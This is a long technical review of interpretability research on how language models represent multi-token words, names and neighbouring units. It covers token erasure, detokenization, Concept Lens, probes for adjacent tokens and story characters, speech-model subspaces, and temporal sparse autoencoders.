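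A name can still be ambiguous at its last token, because the evidence for what it refers to may come later. In "Jordan borders Iraq", the words "borders Iraq" show that Jordan is a country. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) therefore gives the model each sentence twice and reads the name in the second copy, where the model can attend to the whole first copy.

### Token erasure

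In a 2024 study of two Llama models, Feucht and colleagues found that the pieces of a name become harder to read from the hidden state at the name's last token, where one might expect them all to accumulate. They trained probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text, then applied them to names in factual prompts that the models answered correctly.

In the first layers, the probes could recover the current token and the ones before it. At the last token of a name with several tokens, their accuracy then dropped sharply within the early layers, but it dropped much less at first and middle tokens. At single-token names, the probes still recovered the previous token nearly every time. Ordinary words of several tokens showed the same pattern as names of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens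 as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word. The probe for each layer was trained on all kinds of text, so it could miss information about a token that the model stores differently at the end of a name. A lack of relevant training examples seems unlikely to explain the drop in probe accuracy at the last token, because the same names showed no comparable drop at their earlier tokens. A probe trained only on last tokens would be a better test of whether the information is gone.

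Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding the units a model stores. Let δ(t, i) be the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probe gives to the correct token at position t + i, when it reads the hidden state at t. For a sequence of *n* tokens from position *p* to *q*, the score is:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + sum over t from p to q, and i = −1 and −2, of s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

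Here s(t, i) is 1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. For "Cal", "g" and "ary", the score rises if the hidden state at "ary" loses information about "g" and "Cal". For "g" and "ary" alone, losing information about "Cal" lowers the score, because "Cal" is outside the sequence. The score should therefore be higher for the whole name than for part of it.

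Feucht and colleagues listed a model's units by scoring every sequence in a document, choosing the highest-scoring one, and then repeatedly choosing the next highest that didn't overlap with those already chosen. They kept sequences that appeared more than once, which left about 1,800 from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were words or names of several tokens. The sequences included "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", but also fragments such as "enn State". Random sequences would sometimes be complete words too, so the 44.9% is hard to interpret without a comparison with chance.

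The method recovered only about 1.6% of the multi-token words and names in those articles, partly because it dropped sequences it found only once. Recall was 0.3% or lower when the score used any of four other layers instead of layer 9.

Llama-3-8b did even worse, with words and names making up only 5% of the sequences from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its units are longer because its vocabulary is four times larger and splits fewer words. Its list included "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". But no independent list of a model's units exists, so we can't tell whether "by per capita income" is really one of them. The score supports a link between erasure and word boundaries in Llama-2-7b, but it isn't a reliable way to list a model's units.

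### How the pieces become a word

Researchers call the reassembly of words from tokens detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue that a model matches the tokens to an "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

The first experiment tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes 10,000 real words from nonwords made by shuffling the same kinds of tokens. A simple classifier reading the last token reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. On words of three or more tokens, it reached only 61% at the second-to-last token, where the model has not yet read the whole word.

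They used two methods to find out which word the last token represents. For words that are normally one token, they split the word into pieces, or added a typo that had the same effect, and checked whether the hidden state was closest to the original word's embedding. Words that always span several tokens have no such embedding, so they put the hidden state into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word and checked whether it wrote the right one.

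| Input to Llama-2-7b | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words cut into pieces | Over 80%, at layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words that always span several tokens | 64%, at layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the remaining 22.6% of longer words may be missing from the inner lexicon. The model might also represent some of these words but fail to spell them out when asked.

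They also tested whether the model uses the reassembled word. Some feed-forward networks add a vector that resembles the full word. When the researchers removed these additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers, recovery of words such as "eating" fell from 85% to 18%. That drop is partly built in, because they used the same method to choose what to remove and to measure recovery. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring whether the model could name the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after removing random additions, and 41% after removing those that resembled the country's name.

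The reassembled vectors can replace the original tokens. Kaplan and colleagues added such vectors to the vocabulary and adjusted them with a short training run, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model then predicted the next token in Wikipedia text correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% before. This is good evidence that the last token can contain a usable representation of the whole word, at least for words that pass the repetition test.

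*Inside the LLM Word Factory* traced the steps more closely by comparing words that share a piece. In Llama-2-7b, splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" leaves a final hidden state much like that of the intact word, but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" does not. Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. The researchers took the attention output at "or" in the "poor" run and inserted it into the "error" run. At layer 1, the model's second layer, this moved the result 53% of the way towards "poor".

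For words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output had almost no effect, but replacing the feed-forward output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines it with the piece already there. This is more than the ordinary mixing of neighbouring words, because for two-word phrases with the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention replacement closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for words split into pieces on the same measure.

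This process starts earlier than Kaplan and colleagues' results might suggest. They compared the hidden state with embeddings to measure when it resembles the finished word, whereas *Inside the LLM Word Factory* measures when the state contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word. In Llama-2-7b, it mostly does by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The number of layers needed also depends on how a model represents the order of its tokens. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, took one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

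The similar erasure suggests that names work like words. If so, attention brings information from "Space" and "Need" to "le" in the first few layers, feed-forward networks combine the pieces into a representation of the Space Needle, and later layers can add that it is in Seattle.

The studies disagree about whether the feed-forward networks look up a stored word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* multiplied the layer-1 feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength, then fell. The study takes the lack of a jump as evidence against a discrete lookup. But scaling a looked-up vector would probably also have a smooth effect. A better test would gradually change the network's input from the one for "poor" to the one for "error" and check whether its output switches suddenly. Kaplan and colleagues' lexicon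 isn't strictly discrete, since a word can combine several vectors and come from more than one layer.

### How much of the name remains

If the hidden state at a name's last token holds the whole name, a model should be able to write out the name from that state alone. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* tested this by training one vector per layer to prompt the model to do so. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models seem to treat names differently from other text.

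A more revealing baseline uses the embedding of the last token, before any layer has brought in the earlier pieces. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, that embedding was enough to reproduce 33% of the names, compared with 64% from a middle layer. Some of those names were single tokens, and the model could guess others from their endings. A fair estimate of the layers' contribution is therefore about 31 percentage points.

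How common a name was in training text mattered more than how many tokens it had. Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names when it could also read the original sentence. A hidden state may therefore be enough to find a name in the text without containing its full spelling.

A name was easier to reproduce from the average of all its tokens' hidden states than from the last token's hidden state alone. But a linear map from landmarks to their countries worked better with the last token alone. It seems that the last token is the best place to read what a name means, while the earlier tokens still hold some information about its wording.

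These results help interpret token erasure. In Llama-2-7b, probes for a word's pieces lose accuracy in the early layers, yet Kaplan and colleagues could often recover the whole word from layers 5 to 7. The model may represent the word as one item and work out its spelling only when it has to output the word.

### Giving a phrase its own direction

The Jacobian lens ranks single tokens, so it can return "black" when the model represents "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends it to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it should first work out that the object is a black hole.

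Concept Lens begins with highly ranked tokens such as "black". It gives the model each token along with the original prompt, and the model completes it into candidate phrases. To get a direction for "black hole", the method puts the phrase in a fixed text that tells the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It reads the hidden states **h**ₜ over the sentence about France, subtracts the average state **μ**ₜ at each position, and takes a weighted sum:

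**v** = sum over t of αₜ(**h**ₜ − **μ**ₜ)

Because the sentence about France is always the same, the remainder should come mainly from the phrase. Gong and colleagues set the weights αₜ using a separate set of single-token words. They also adapt **v** to other layers by finding a vector with a similar effect under the lens.

Phrases and single tokens then compete in one ranking. If **h** is the hidden state under study, J the lens matrix for its layer and **u** a token's row in the unembedding matrix, the scores are, up to a factor shared by all candidates:

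score(phrase) = cos(norm(J**v**), norm(J**h**))

score(token) = cos(**u**, norm(J**h**))

The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to generate the phrase, so a familiar expression doesn't score higher just for being predictable.

Gong and colleagues tested the directions on 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", derived a direction from the pieces, and looked for the closest match among the lens directions of the 500 whole words. The right word came first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases across five models. Averaging the directions of the two pieces did much worse, finding the right word in at most 66.8% of cases.

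The full method was less successful on 2,400 prompts that required an unwritten intermediate concept of several tokens. On average, the target was among the top ten entries at some layer in 36.6% of cases. This rose to 54.5% with a newer lens designed to be more accurate in early layers. When the researchers added the target to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, so most failures occurred because the method hadn't proposed the right phrase.

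The model proposes candidate phrases after reading the prompt, so they may reflect what the prompt implies rather than what the hidden state contains. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing only the hidden state with one from another prompt. The ranking shifted towards that prompt's concept, so the score responds to the hidden state.

The replacement experiments used pairs of prompts with the same question about different concepts. Each replacement removed the original concept's direction from the hidden state and added the other's. A replacement counted as clean if the other concept's answer entered the model's top ten next tokens and the original answer was not among them. This happened in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens. Adding random directions of the same size gave the same result in less than 2% of trials. Removing the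 original concept without adding another rarely promoted the other answer.

These are good results for phrases, but they don't show that the model used the new concept to work out its answer. The direction for "black hole" comes from text that follows the phrase, so it may already contain some of "event horizon". Comparing it with random directions can't rule that out. One could make the same replacement in prompts that ask other questions about the two concepts. If the model used the new concept, its answer to each question should change to fit that concept.

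### What one position can show about the whole

A probe at the first token of a name can't identify the full name from that token alone. If it returns "Space Needle" at "Space", it has detected either the model's prediction of what comes next or a name from earlier in the text.

A middle token narrows the possibilities, and its hidden state also helps carry information about the first token to later positions. When *Inside the LLM Word Factory* replaced the states at the middle positions of five-token words with states from a different word, similarity to the intact word fell by up to 21%. A probe at "Need" may therefore detect information about "Space" being carried to "le", or a correct prediction of the ending.

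A probe at the last token can support the claim that the model has combined the pieces, if it does better than a probe that is given only the last piece. Even then, the probe may not return the name that appears in the text. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the method for reproducing names returned "City of Lights" at "Lights" in some layers and "Paris" in a later one. "Paris" could be the meaning the model has assigned to the phrase, or a related word that it predicts for later text.

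Models also combine some token sequences into units more fully than others. When Llama-2-7b receives "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it continues much as it does after the intact word. When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Among all the split words in that study, the 20% most similar to their intact forms led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the least similar 20%.

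A unit can also begin to form before its last token. Some heads that attend to the end of "windowpane", the token "ane", also attend to "p", and Feucht, Todd and colleagues suggest that the model may already have predicted the word at "p". Concept Lens can give a direction to any phrase, so a high rank doesn't show that the model stores the phrase as a unit. On a logic puzzle with inconsistent clues, the method ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly. The model may well have represented the contradiction, but it probably doesn't store those four words as one unit.

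## Separating several units held in one vector

The hidden state at "Need" in "Space Needle" can contain information about "Space" as well as "Need". To read one without the other, a researcher has to know how they are separated within the vector, if they are.

### What one word's vector reveals about the others

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, asked an early form of this question about three older models, BERT, ELMo and GPT. BERT and ELMo read a sentence in both directions, while GPT can use only the words so far. Klafka and Ettinger generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained small neural networks to answer a question about one word using the vector of another. For example, a network had to tell whether the subject was singular or plural using only the vector at "questioned".

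They built the sentences so that the other words didn't reveal the answer. When testing for grammatical number, they used only past-tense verbs, because a present-tense verb like "questions" would reveal a singular subject. They also ran the same test on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever the sentence. GloVe scored at chance on every word except the target, so any success on the other words had to come from information the model had moved between words.

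GPT's vectors at every word after the subject revealed the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. The vector at the object noun revealed more about the subject than about the object. But BERT's vectors at other words gave the subject's gender only about 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Extra words between subject and object, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", made little difference. Picking the exact subject from 30 nouns was harder, with accuracy far above chance but well below 100%.

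In principle, a hidden state contains much more than this. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, in a decoder-only transformer, different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. With unlimited numerical precision, that vector would therefore determine the whole input. Token erasure would then make the earlier pieces of a name harder to read without destroying the information. Whether a probe or a later layer can read a unit separately therefore depends on how the vector encodes that unit, not just on whether the vector contains it.

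### A vector as a sum of two units

Suppose a hidden state holds one property of two units. Let *a* be the property's value for the current unit and *b* its value for the previous one. If each value has its own direction of length 1, then:

**h** = a**u**₀ + b**u**₁ + noise

The overlap between the directions is their cosine, c = **u**₀ · **u**₁. The simplest way to read *a* is to project the hidden state onto **u**₀:

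**u**₀ · **h** = a + cb + noise

If the directions are orthogonal, *c* is zero and the projection returns *a* without any trace of the neighbour.

Now suppose that *c* is 0.6, *a* is 2 and *b* is 5. Leaving out the noise, the projection onto **u**₀ gives 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5, and more than half of that comes from the neighbour. The projection onto **u**₁ gives 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2. A researcher who knows both directions can solve for the two values together:

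a = (**u**₀ · **h** − c **u**₁ · **h**) / (1 − c²) = (5 − 0.6 × 6.2) / 0.64 = 2

This removes the leak but amplifies the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, its variance in the answer grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − c²), which is 1.56 here and 5.3 at a cosine of 0.9.

Suppose the current value is 2 and the previous value is 5. If the vector encodes both along the same direction, it contains only their sum, 7. Swapping the values gives the same vector, so no probe can recover their order.

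Overlap also causes problems for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that moving a hidden state along one feature's direction also changes any feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it. If **u**₀ and **u**₁ have a cosine of 0.6, adding 1 along **u**₀ raises the projection onto **u**₁ by 0.6. Moving along **u**₀ − 0.6**u**₁ instead would leave that projection unchanged. Similarly, in the model that counts in twos, an edit aimed at a later number also changed the current one.

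Real hidden states hold far more than two values, which leaves plenty of room for nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. But these small overlaps add up when many units are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a vector that holds 100 active concepts out of a possible million. Recovering them takes roughly 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and roughly 20,000 with a linear probe. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the underlying formulas leave out constant factors. Still, a typical hidden state of 4,096 dimensions falls between the two, so a linear probe might fail to isolate a concept even if the model stores it along a straight line.

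Conversely, a linear probe can succeed even when the network has no special direction for the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed a scrambled version of two coordinates to networks with random, untrained weights. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend also predicting the network's vector from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained over 99% of the variance in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in a random one. In any language model, a single neighbouring word would explain little of the variance in the hidden state, which also encodes much else. For neighbour probes, the more useful lesson is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of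 the model.

### Units that usually occur together

A probe learns its weights from examples rather than being given the directions **u**₀ and **u**₁, so it will use any feature that helps predict the label. Suppose a probe has to detect that the previous token was "New", and in most of its training examples the current token is "York". It can then succeed by detecting "York", even if the model stores the two tokens along orthogonal directions.

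The overlap model shows how this contaminates the simplest method, which subtracts one average hidden state from another. Let *b* be 1 if the previous token is "New" and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1 if the current token is "York". The difference between the averages for *b* = 1 and *b* = 0 is:

**v** = **u**₁ + [P(a = 1 | b = 1) − P(a = 1 | b = 0)] **u**₀

If "York" follows "New" in 80% of the examples and never follows anything else, **v** contains 0.8 times the direction for "York". Steering with **v** therefore adds the directions for both words.

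One remedy is to build sentences in which the neighbours give no clue, as Klafka and Ettinger did. Another is to test the probe on combinations absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts. The training examples contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, the test examples contain concepts 1 and 3, and the probe must detect whether concept 1 is strongly active. Concept 2 gives no clue because it is present in every training example, though they describe the danger as a probe that tracks it. A more useful shortcut is to treat concept 3 as evidence against concept 1, since the two never appear together in training. A probe that does this will do well in training and fail on the test.

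In larger simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right about 83% of the time on new combinations. A method given the true directions reached about 97%. These simulations used more concepts than dimensions, so some of the probes' errors come from overlapping directions rather than shortcuts.

Vision researchers can run such tests easily because they can generate an image with any combination of properties. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained probes on 10% of the possible combinations of properties such as shape, size and position, then tested the probes on unseen combinations. The probes did better on models whose vectors were closer to a sum of separate parts, one for each property.

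Text is less flexible, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts. A small version would be easy to make for neighbouring tokens. One could train a probe to identify the previous token on "New York" and "North Dakota", then test it on "North York" and "New Dakota". If it returned "New" at "York" in "North York", it would be inferring the previous token from the current one.

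An easier check is to score each probe on labels it was not trained for. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this for pairs of concepts, because a probe for one concept should do no better than chance on an unrelated one. The check works only if the two labels are uncorrelated in the test data. It matters because probes do sometimes confuse concepts. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which a probe predicted one attribute from representations that mainly encoded another. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate linear classifiers often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

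### Speech sounds

Speech is good for studying overlapping units because its sounds physically overlap and linguists have labelled recordings with where each sound begins and ends. A speaker starts moving towards the next sound before finishing the current one, and traces of a finished sound persist into the next. Phoneticians call this coarticulation. Serrano and Musialski (2026), in *The Shape of Speech*, give the example of "too", where the lips narrow for the "oo" during the "t" and stay narrow during a following "m". A recording of the "t" therefore already contains information about the vowel.

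In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (March 2026) examined how three speech models handle neighbouring sounds. The models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learn from unlabelled recordings by filling in hidden stretches of audio. They compute one vector, called a frame, for about every 20 milliseconds of audio. They don't generate text, and each frame can draw on the audio that comes after it, so information about the next sound is not evidence of planning here.

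Choi and colleagues start from the problem of identical directions. Some consonants, such as "b" and "d", are voiced, which means that the vocal cords vibrate, while "p" and "t" are not. If a model added the same voicing vector for every voiced sound nearby, a frame couldn't show which of the sounds was voiced. To find out whether the models avoid this, Choi and colleagues took the frame at the middle of each sound and computed:

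**v**(current) = average if the current sound is voiced − average if it is not

**v**(previous) = average if the previous sound is voiced − average if it is not

They did the same for the next sound and for sounds two places away. They tested eight features in all, including nasality and tongue height. In the final layer of WavLM, vectors for different positions were close to orthogonal. The features related to one another in much the same way within each position. For example, the vectors for "high" and "low" pointed in opposite directions. Vectors for sounds farther from the current one were shorter. These results held for English sentences and for words from 95 languages that were not in the models' training data.

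These subspaces follow the boundaries between sounds. When a voiced sound follows an unvoiced one, the frames align more with the vector for "the next sound is voiced" before the boundary and more with the vector for "the current sound is voiced" after it. Averaged over many boundaries in WavLM, the two alignments crossed at the frame where annotators had marked the boundary. So the model stores the same fact in a different subspace once the sound begins, and the timing of this change depends on the sounds themselves, not on a fixed number of milliseconds.

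The directions for "the previous sound is voiced" and "the current sound is voiced" are nearly orthogonal, as unrelated directions in a large space generally are. This is important because the two describe the same property. Neighbouring sounds are not independent, so each average should contain some of the neighbour's direction, like the vector for "New" above. That would usually make the directions more similar, so it is unlikely to explain the low cosines.

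Choi and colleagues also summarise the separation across all layers and models, but this summary is less informative because its comparison group includes pairs that would differ anyway, such as a vowel feature and a consonant feature. Comparing whole subspaces would be more thorough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts a separate orthogonal subspace for each conditionally independent factor behind the data, and compares the subspaces by counting dimensions. If two orthogonal subspaces each have eight effective dimensions, together they have 16, and any overlap reduces the total.

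Directions that are separate on average may still be hard to read from a single frame. Choi and colleagues tested this with vector arithmetic, checking for example whether the vector for "b" minus "d" plus "t" comes close to "p". This worked for the current sound and to some extent for its immediate neighbours, but hardly at all for sounds two positions away, even though averaging had revealed directions for those sounds. In the overlap model, distant sounds have small values that stand out from the noise only after averaging. The researchers didn't alter any of the vectors, so the study doesn't show whether later layers rely on the separation.

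A frame can even reveal a sound that the speaker left out. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied recordings of African American English, in which speakers often drop the last consonant of a word like "test". They took words ending in "nt" or "nd" where the speaker had dropped the last consonant, and trained a small network to tell the two endings apart from the frames of the "n". They then tested it on full pronunciations by other speakers. At the best layers, these networks were right 93% to 96% of the time, compared with 46% to 53% after training on shuffled labels.

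Mojarad and Tang connect their results to coarticulation, but the models had processed the whole utterance, so they could also have recognised the word. If a model identifies "want" from its other sounds and the rest of the sentence, the frames of the "n" may reflect the "t" in the word's usual pronunciation. The probe could also have learned individual words, since the data were split by speaker, not by word. Testing the probe on new words would address this. To address word recognition by the model, one could give it only the audio up to the end of the "n", ideally in invented words.

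### Characters in a story

Text models seem to separate neighbouring tokens in a similar way. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided a text model's vectors into subspaces without labels. One 64-dimensional subspace mostly held the previous token and almost nothing about the current one. Another mostly held the exact current token. The division was imperfect, since a subspace that held only the current token in some texts also held the two tokens before it in another text.

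Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied larger units. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in turn, using four sentences for each. Each description suggests one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty, without naming it. They read the hidden states of Qwen3-32B at the full stop of every sentence, in layer 45 of 64, and tried to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

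An ordinary probe uses the same weights everywhere. But a model might represent "patient" along one direction while describing Alice and along another once it has moved on to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained a multi-slot probe, which has several linear classifiers with weights W₁ to W_K. For each character *e*, a router R_e uses the hidden state to decide how much weight each classifier gets:

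**α** = softmax(R_eᵀ**h**)

P(trait) = softmax(α₁W₁ᵀ**h** + … + α_K W_Kᵀ**h**)

Nothing in the training tells the probe what each classifier is for. Yet one of them came to predict the trait of whichever character the text was describing, and another the trait of the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. Extra slots mainly helped with characters further back, especially the first one. These are the overall accuracies:

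| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These figures look low because they cover every character mentioned so far, including those from many sentences earlier. There are 36 possible pairings of the character being described with a character whose trait the probe must predict. In 8 of these, the probe must predict the current character's trait, and in 7, the previous character's. A probe that was always right about the current character and otherwise guessed among the 15 traits would score about 27%. If it was also always right about the previous character, it would score about 46%. These scores are close to the results for one and two slots. They also fit the detailed results for Qwen3-32B, where the four-slot probe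 was nearly perfect on the current character and strong on the previous one. It did much worse on older characters, except the first, whose trait could still be read deep into the text.

A simpler method gave the same pattern. Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate classifier for every combination of position and character, and these reached 50.3% overall, so the unusual probe is unlikely to have produced the slots. However, the descriptions came from a shared pool and the researchers split the data by prompt, so the same description may have appeared in both training and testing. The probe could then have learned to recognise descriptions instead of traits.

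The probe's weights for the current-entity and prior-entity slots were almost uncorrelated (0.11). This correlation compares the directions the probe reads, which may differ from those the model uses for storage. In the overlap model with equal noise everywhere, the best reading directions for two units have a cosine of −c, so a value near zero suggests that the units are stored in nearly orthogonal directions. Random error in the weights would also lower the correlation, and training the probe twice on different prompts would show by how much.

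The slots also arrange the traits differently. Two traits with similar weights in one slot often had less similar weights in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns was only 0.34. In the speech models, by contrast, each position had roughly the same arrangement of features. Qwen3-32B seems to do more than copy a character's description unchanged into a second subspace.

### Which slots the model uses

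Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the copy of the previous character. They gave it short lists of six characters with one trait each. In one list, Alice is tall, the next character, Bob, is cool, and Carol and David follow. To test the copy of Alice, they changed either the hidden states at Bob's tokens or the vectors computed from them. For comparison, they also made changes at Alice's own tokens.

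| Question | Change at Alice's own tokens | Change at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Clear effect |
| Is anyone tall? | Clear effect | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | Clear effect | Almost none |

For the question about order, they ran the model on a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They copied the states at Bob's and David's tokens from that run into the original one. This made the model more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob". The effect was larger when they copied only the keys, the vectors that determine where attention heads attend, than when they copied only the values, the vectors that the heads pass on. The heads apparently attend to a position marked "the previous character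 is Alice" and take the name from there.

For the question about opposites, they steered at the word "cool" so that the character before Bob would seem uncool. This made "yes" more likely, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. The steering worked only when they changed the input to the feed-forward networks, which suggests that these networks compare the two traits held at that position.

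The copy had virtually no effect on whether the model reported a tall character, although a probe can read the trait there. This null result is more convincing than the failed patches at the line break in Qwen and Llama couplets. In a couplet, the patched line break contradicts the last word of the first line, and the model may rely on the word instead. In the test about tall characters, one tall character anywhere in the list is enough for a "yes", so a model that used the copy should have answered differently. The test about names is open to the same objection as the couplets, because the copy conflicts with the information at the character's own tokens.

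The couplet experiments showed that a model can leave readable information unused. Bogdan and Lindsey add that a model can use the same information for one question but not another. A researcher who tested only "Is anyone tall?" would have concluded that the copy has no effect. All four tests used one model and short lists with a fixed format, so other models may use the information differently.

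Some sentences make it hard for a model to avoid storing two facts in one place. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.", "food" comes after both names and both verbs, so the model has to connect the word to two people at once. Bogdan and Lindsey asked various models to complete sentences such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Qwen3-32B did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and much larger open models also often failed. Most models were almost perfect when the same facts came in four separate sentences.

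Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A model could score up to 75% by storing one connection per object and guessing the other, so a score in that range would not show that it handles both. Even the success of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't prove that they hold both connections in one vector. As Bogdan and Lindsey note, a model could store one at "food" and the other at the full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey looked only at these two models' answers, so they can't tell which of the two happens.

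## Feature dictionaries trained one position at a time

Bogdan and Lindsey could look for slots in Qwen3-32B because they had a label for every character's trait. Without labels, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder. But standard training doesn't use information about which hidden states are neighbours, so it doesn't favour features for units that span several positions.

### The independence assumption

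For a text with T positions, the usual objective is:

loss = sum over t from 1 to T of [‖**h**ₜ − W_dec **z**ₜ‖² + β R(**z**ₜ)]

Here **z**ₜ lists the feature activities at position *t*, which the encoder computes from **h**ₜ alone. The first term is the error in reconstructing the hidden state. R is a penalty on activity, usually the sum of the activities, and β sets its weight. Some versions limit the number of active features instead. TopK keeps the *k* most active features at each position, while BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per position across a batch.

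Each term involves only one position, so shuffling the positions would not change the total. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this amounts to assuming independence over time. Minimising a squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable features under a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of features in advance. If the penalty adds up over positions, the prior multiplies:

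P(**z**₁, …, **z**_T) ∝ exp(−βR(**z**₁)) × … × exp(−βR(**z**_T))

Under this prior, a cosmology feature is no more likely to be active at one position if it was active at the previous one. The prior is also the same at every position, so it implies about as many active features at the start of a text as 500 tokens later.

Lubana and colleagues prove that a tight limit on the number of active features can also break up gradual changes. If the hidden states around some point vary in ten independent directions but the autoencoder can use only five features at a time, it has to use different sets of features for nearly identical hidden states to keep the error low. A slowly developing topic could then look like a series of unrelated features. This applies most directly when the limit is the same at every position, since BatchTopK can use more features at positions that need them.

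Features learned under the independence assumption can still depend on one another across positions, because attention has already brought earlier information into each hidden state. An ordinary dictionary can therefore have a feature that stays active throughout a passage, although the training objective doesn't reward that continuity.

### How context changes the hidden states

Lubana and colleagues measured two language models' hidden states on text from the Pile and compared them with artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. The number of dimensions needed to describe the real hidden states rose steadily with position, while the number for the artificial data barely changed. The correlation between neighbouring hidden states also depended on their position in the text.

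They then tried to express each hidden state as a combination of earlier ones. With 500 earlier tokens, this explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of that comes from having so many vectors to combine, since even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a typical vector in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B. But the comparison with artificial data supports the main claim that real hidden states depend on their context in ways that change through the text.

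Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in individual features of ordinary dictionaries. They measured how much of the rise along a feature's direction remained in later hidden states after the feature became active. The rise faded much more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents, so its persistence depended on the continuity of the whole document.

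They also tested whether a feature's past activity could help the dictionary rebuild the current hidden state. It helped only slightly, removing at most 0.9% of the remaining error even when it came from the previous token. This is compatible with the 80% figure, because the current hidden state already contains most of what the context contributes. Ignoring neighbouring tokens therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. The stronger objection to ordinary training is that it may produce the wrong features.

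### Separating what the past explains

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, the Temporal Feature Analyzer, divides each hidden state into a part that earlier hidden states can explain and a part that is new:

loss = sum over t of [‖**h**ₜ − D(**p**ₜ + **n**ₜ)‖² + β R(**n**ₜ)]

An attention layer computes **p**ₜ from earlier hidden states, and an ordinary sparse encoder computes **n**ₜ from what is left. Both use the same dictionary D. Only the new part, **n**ₜ, has to be sparse, so the independence assumption now applies to that part alone.

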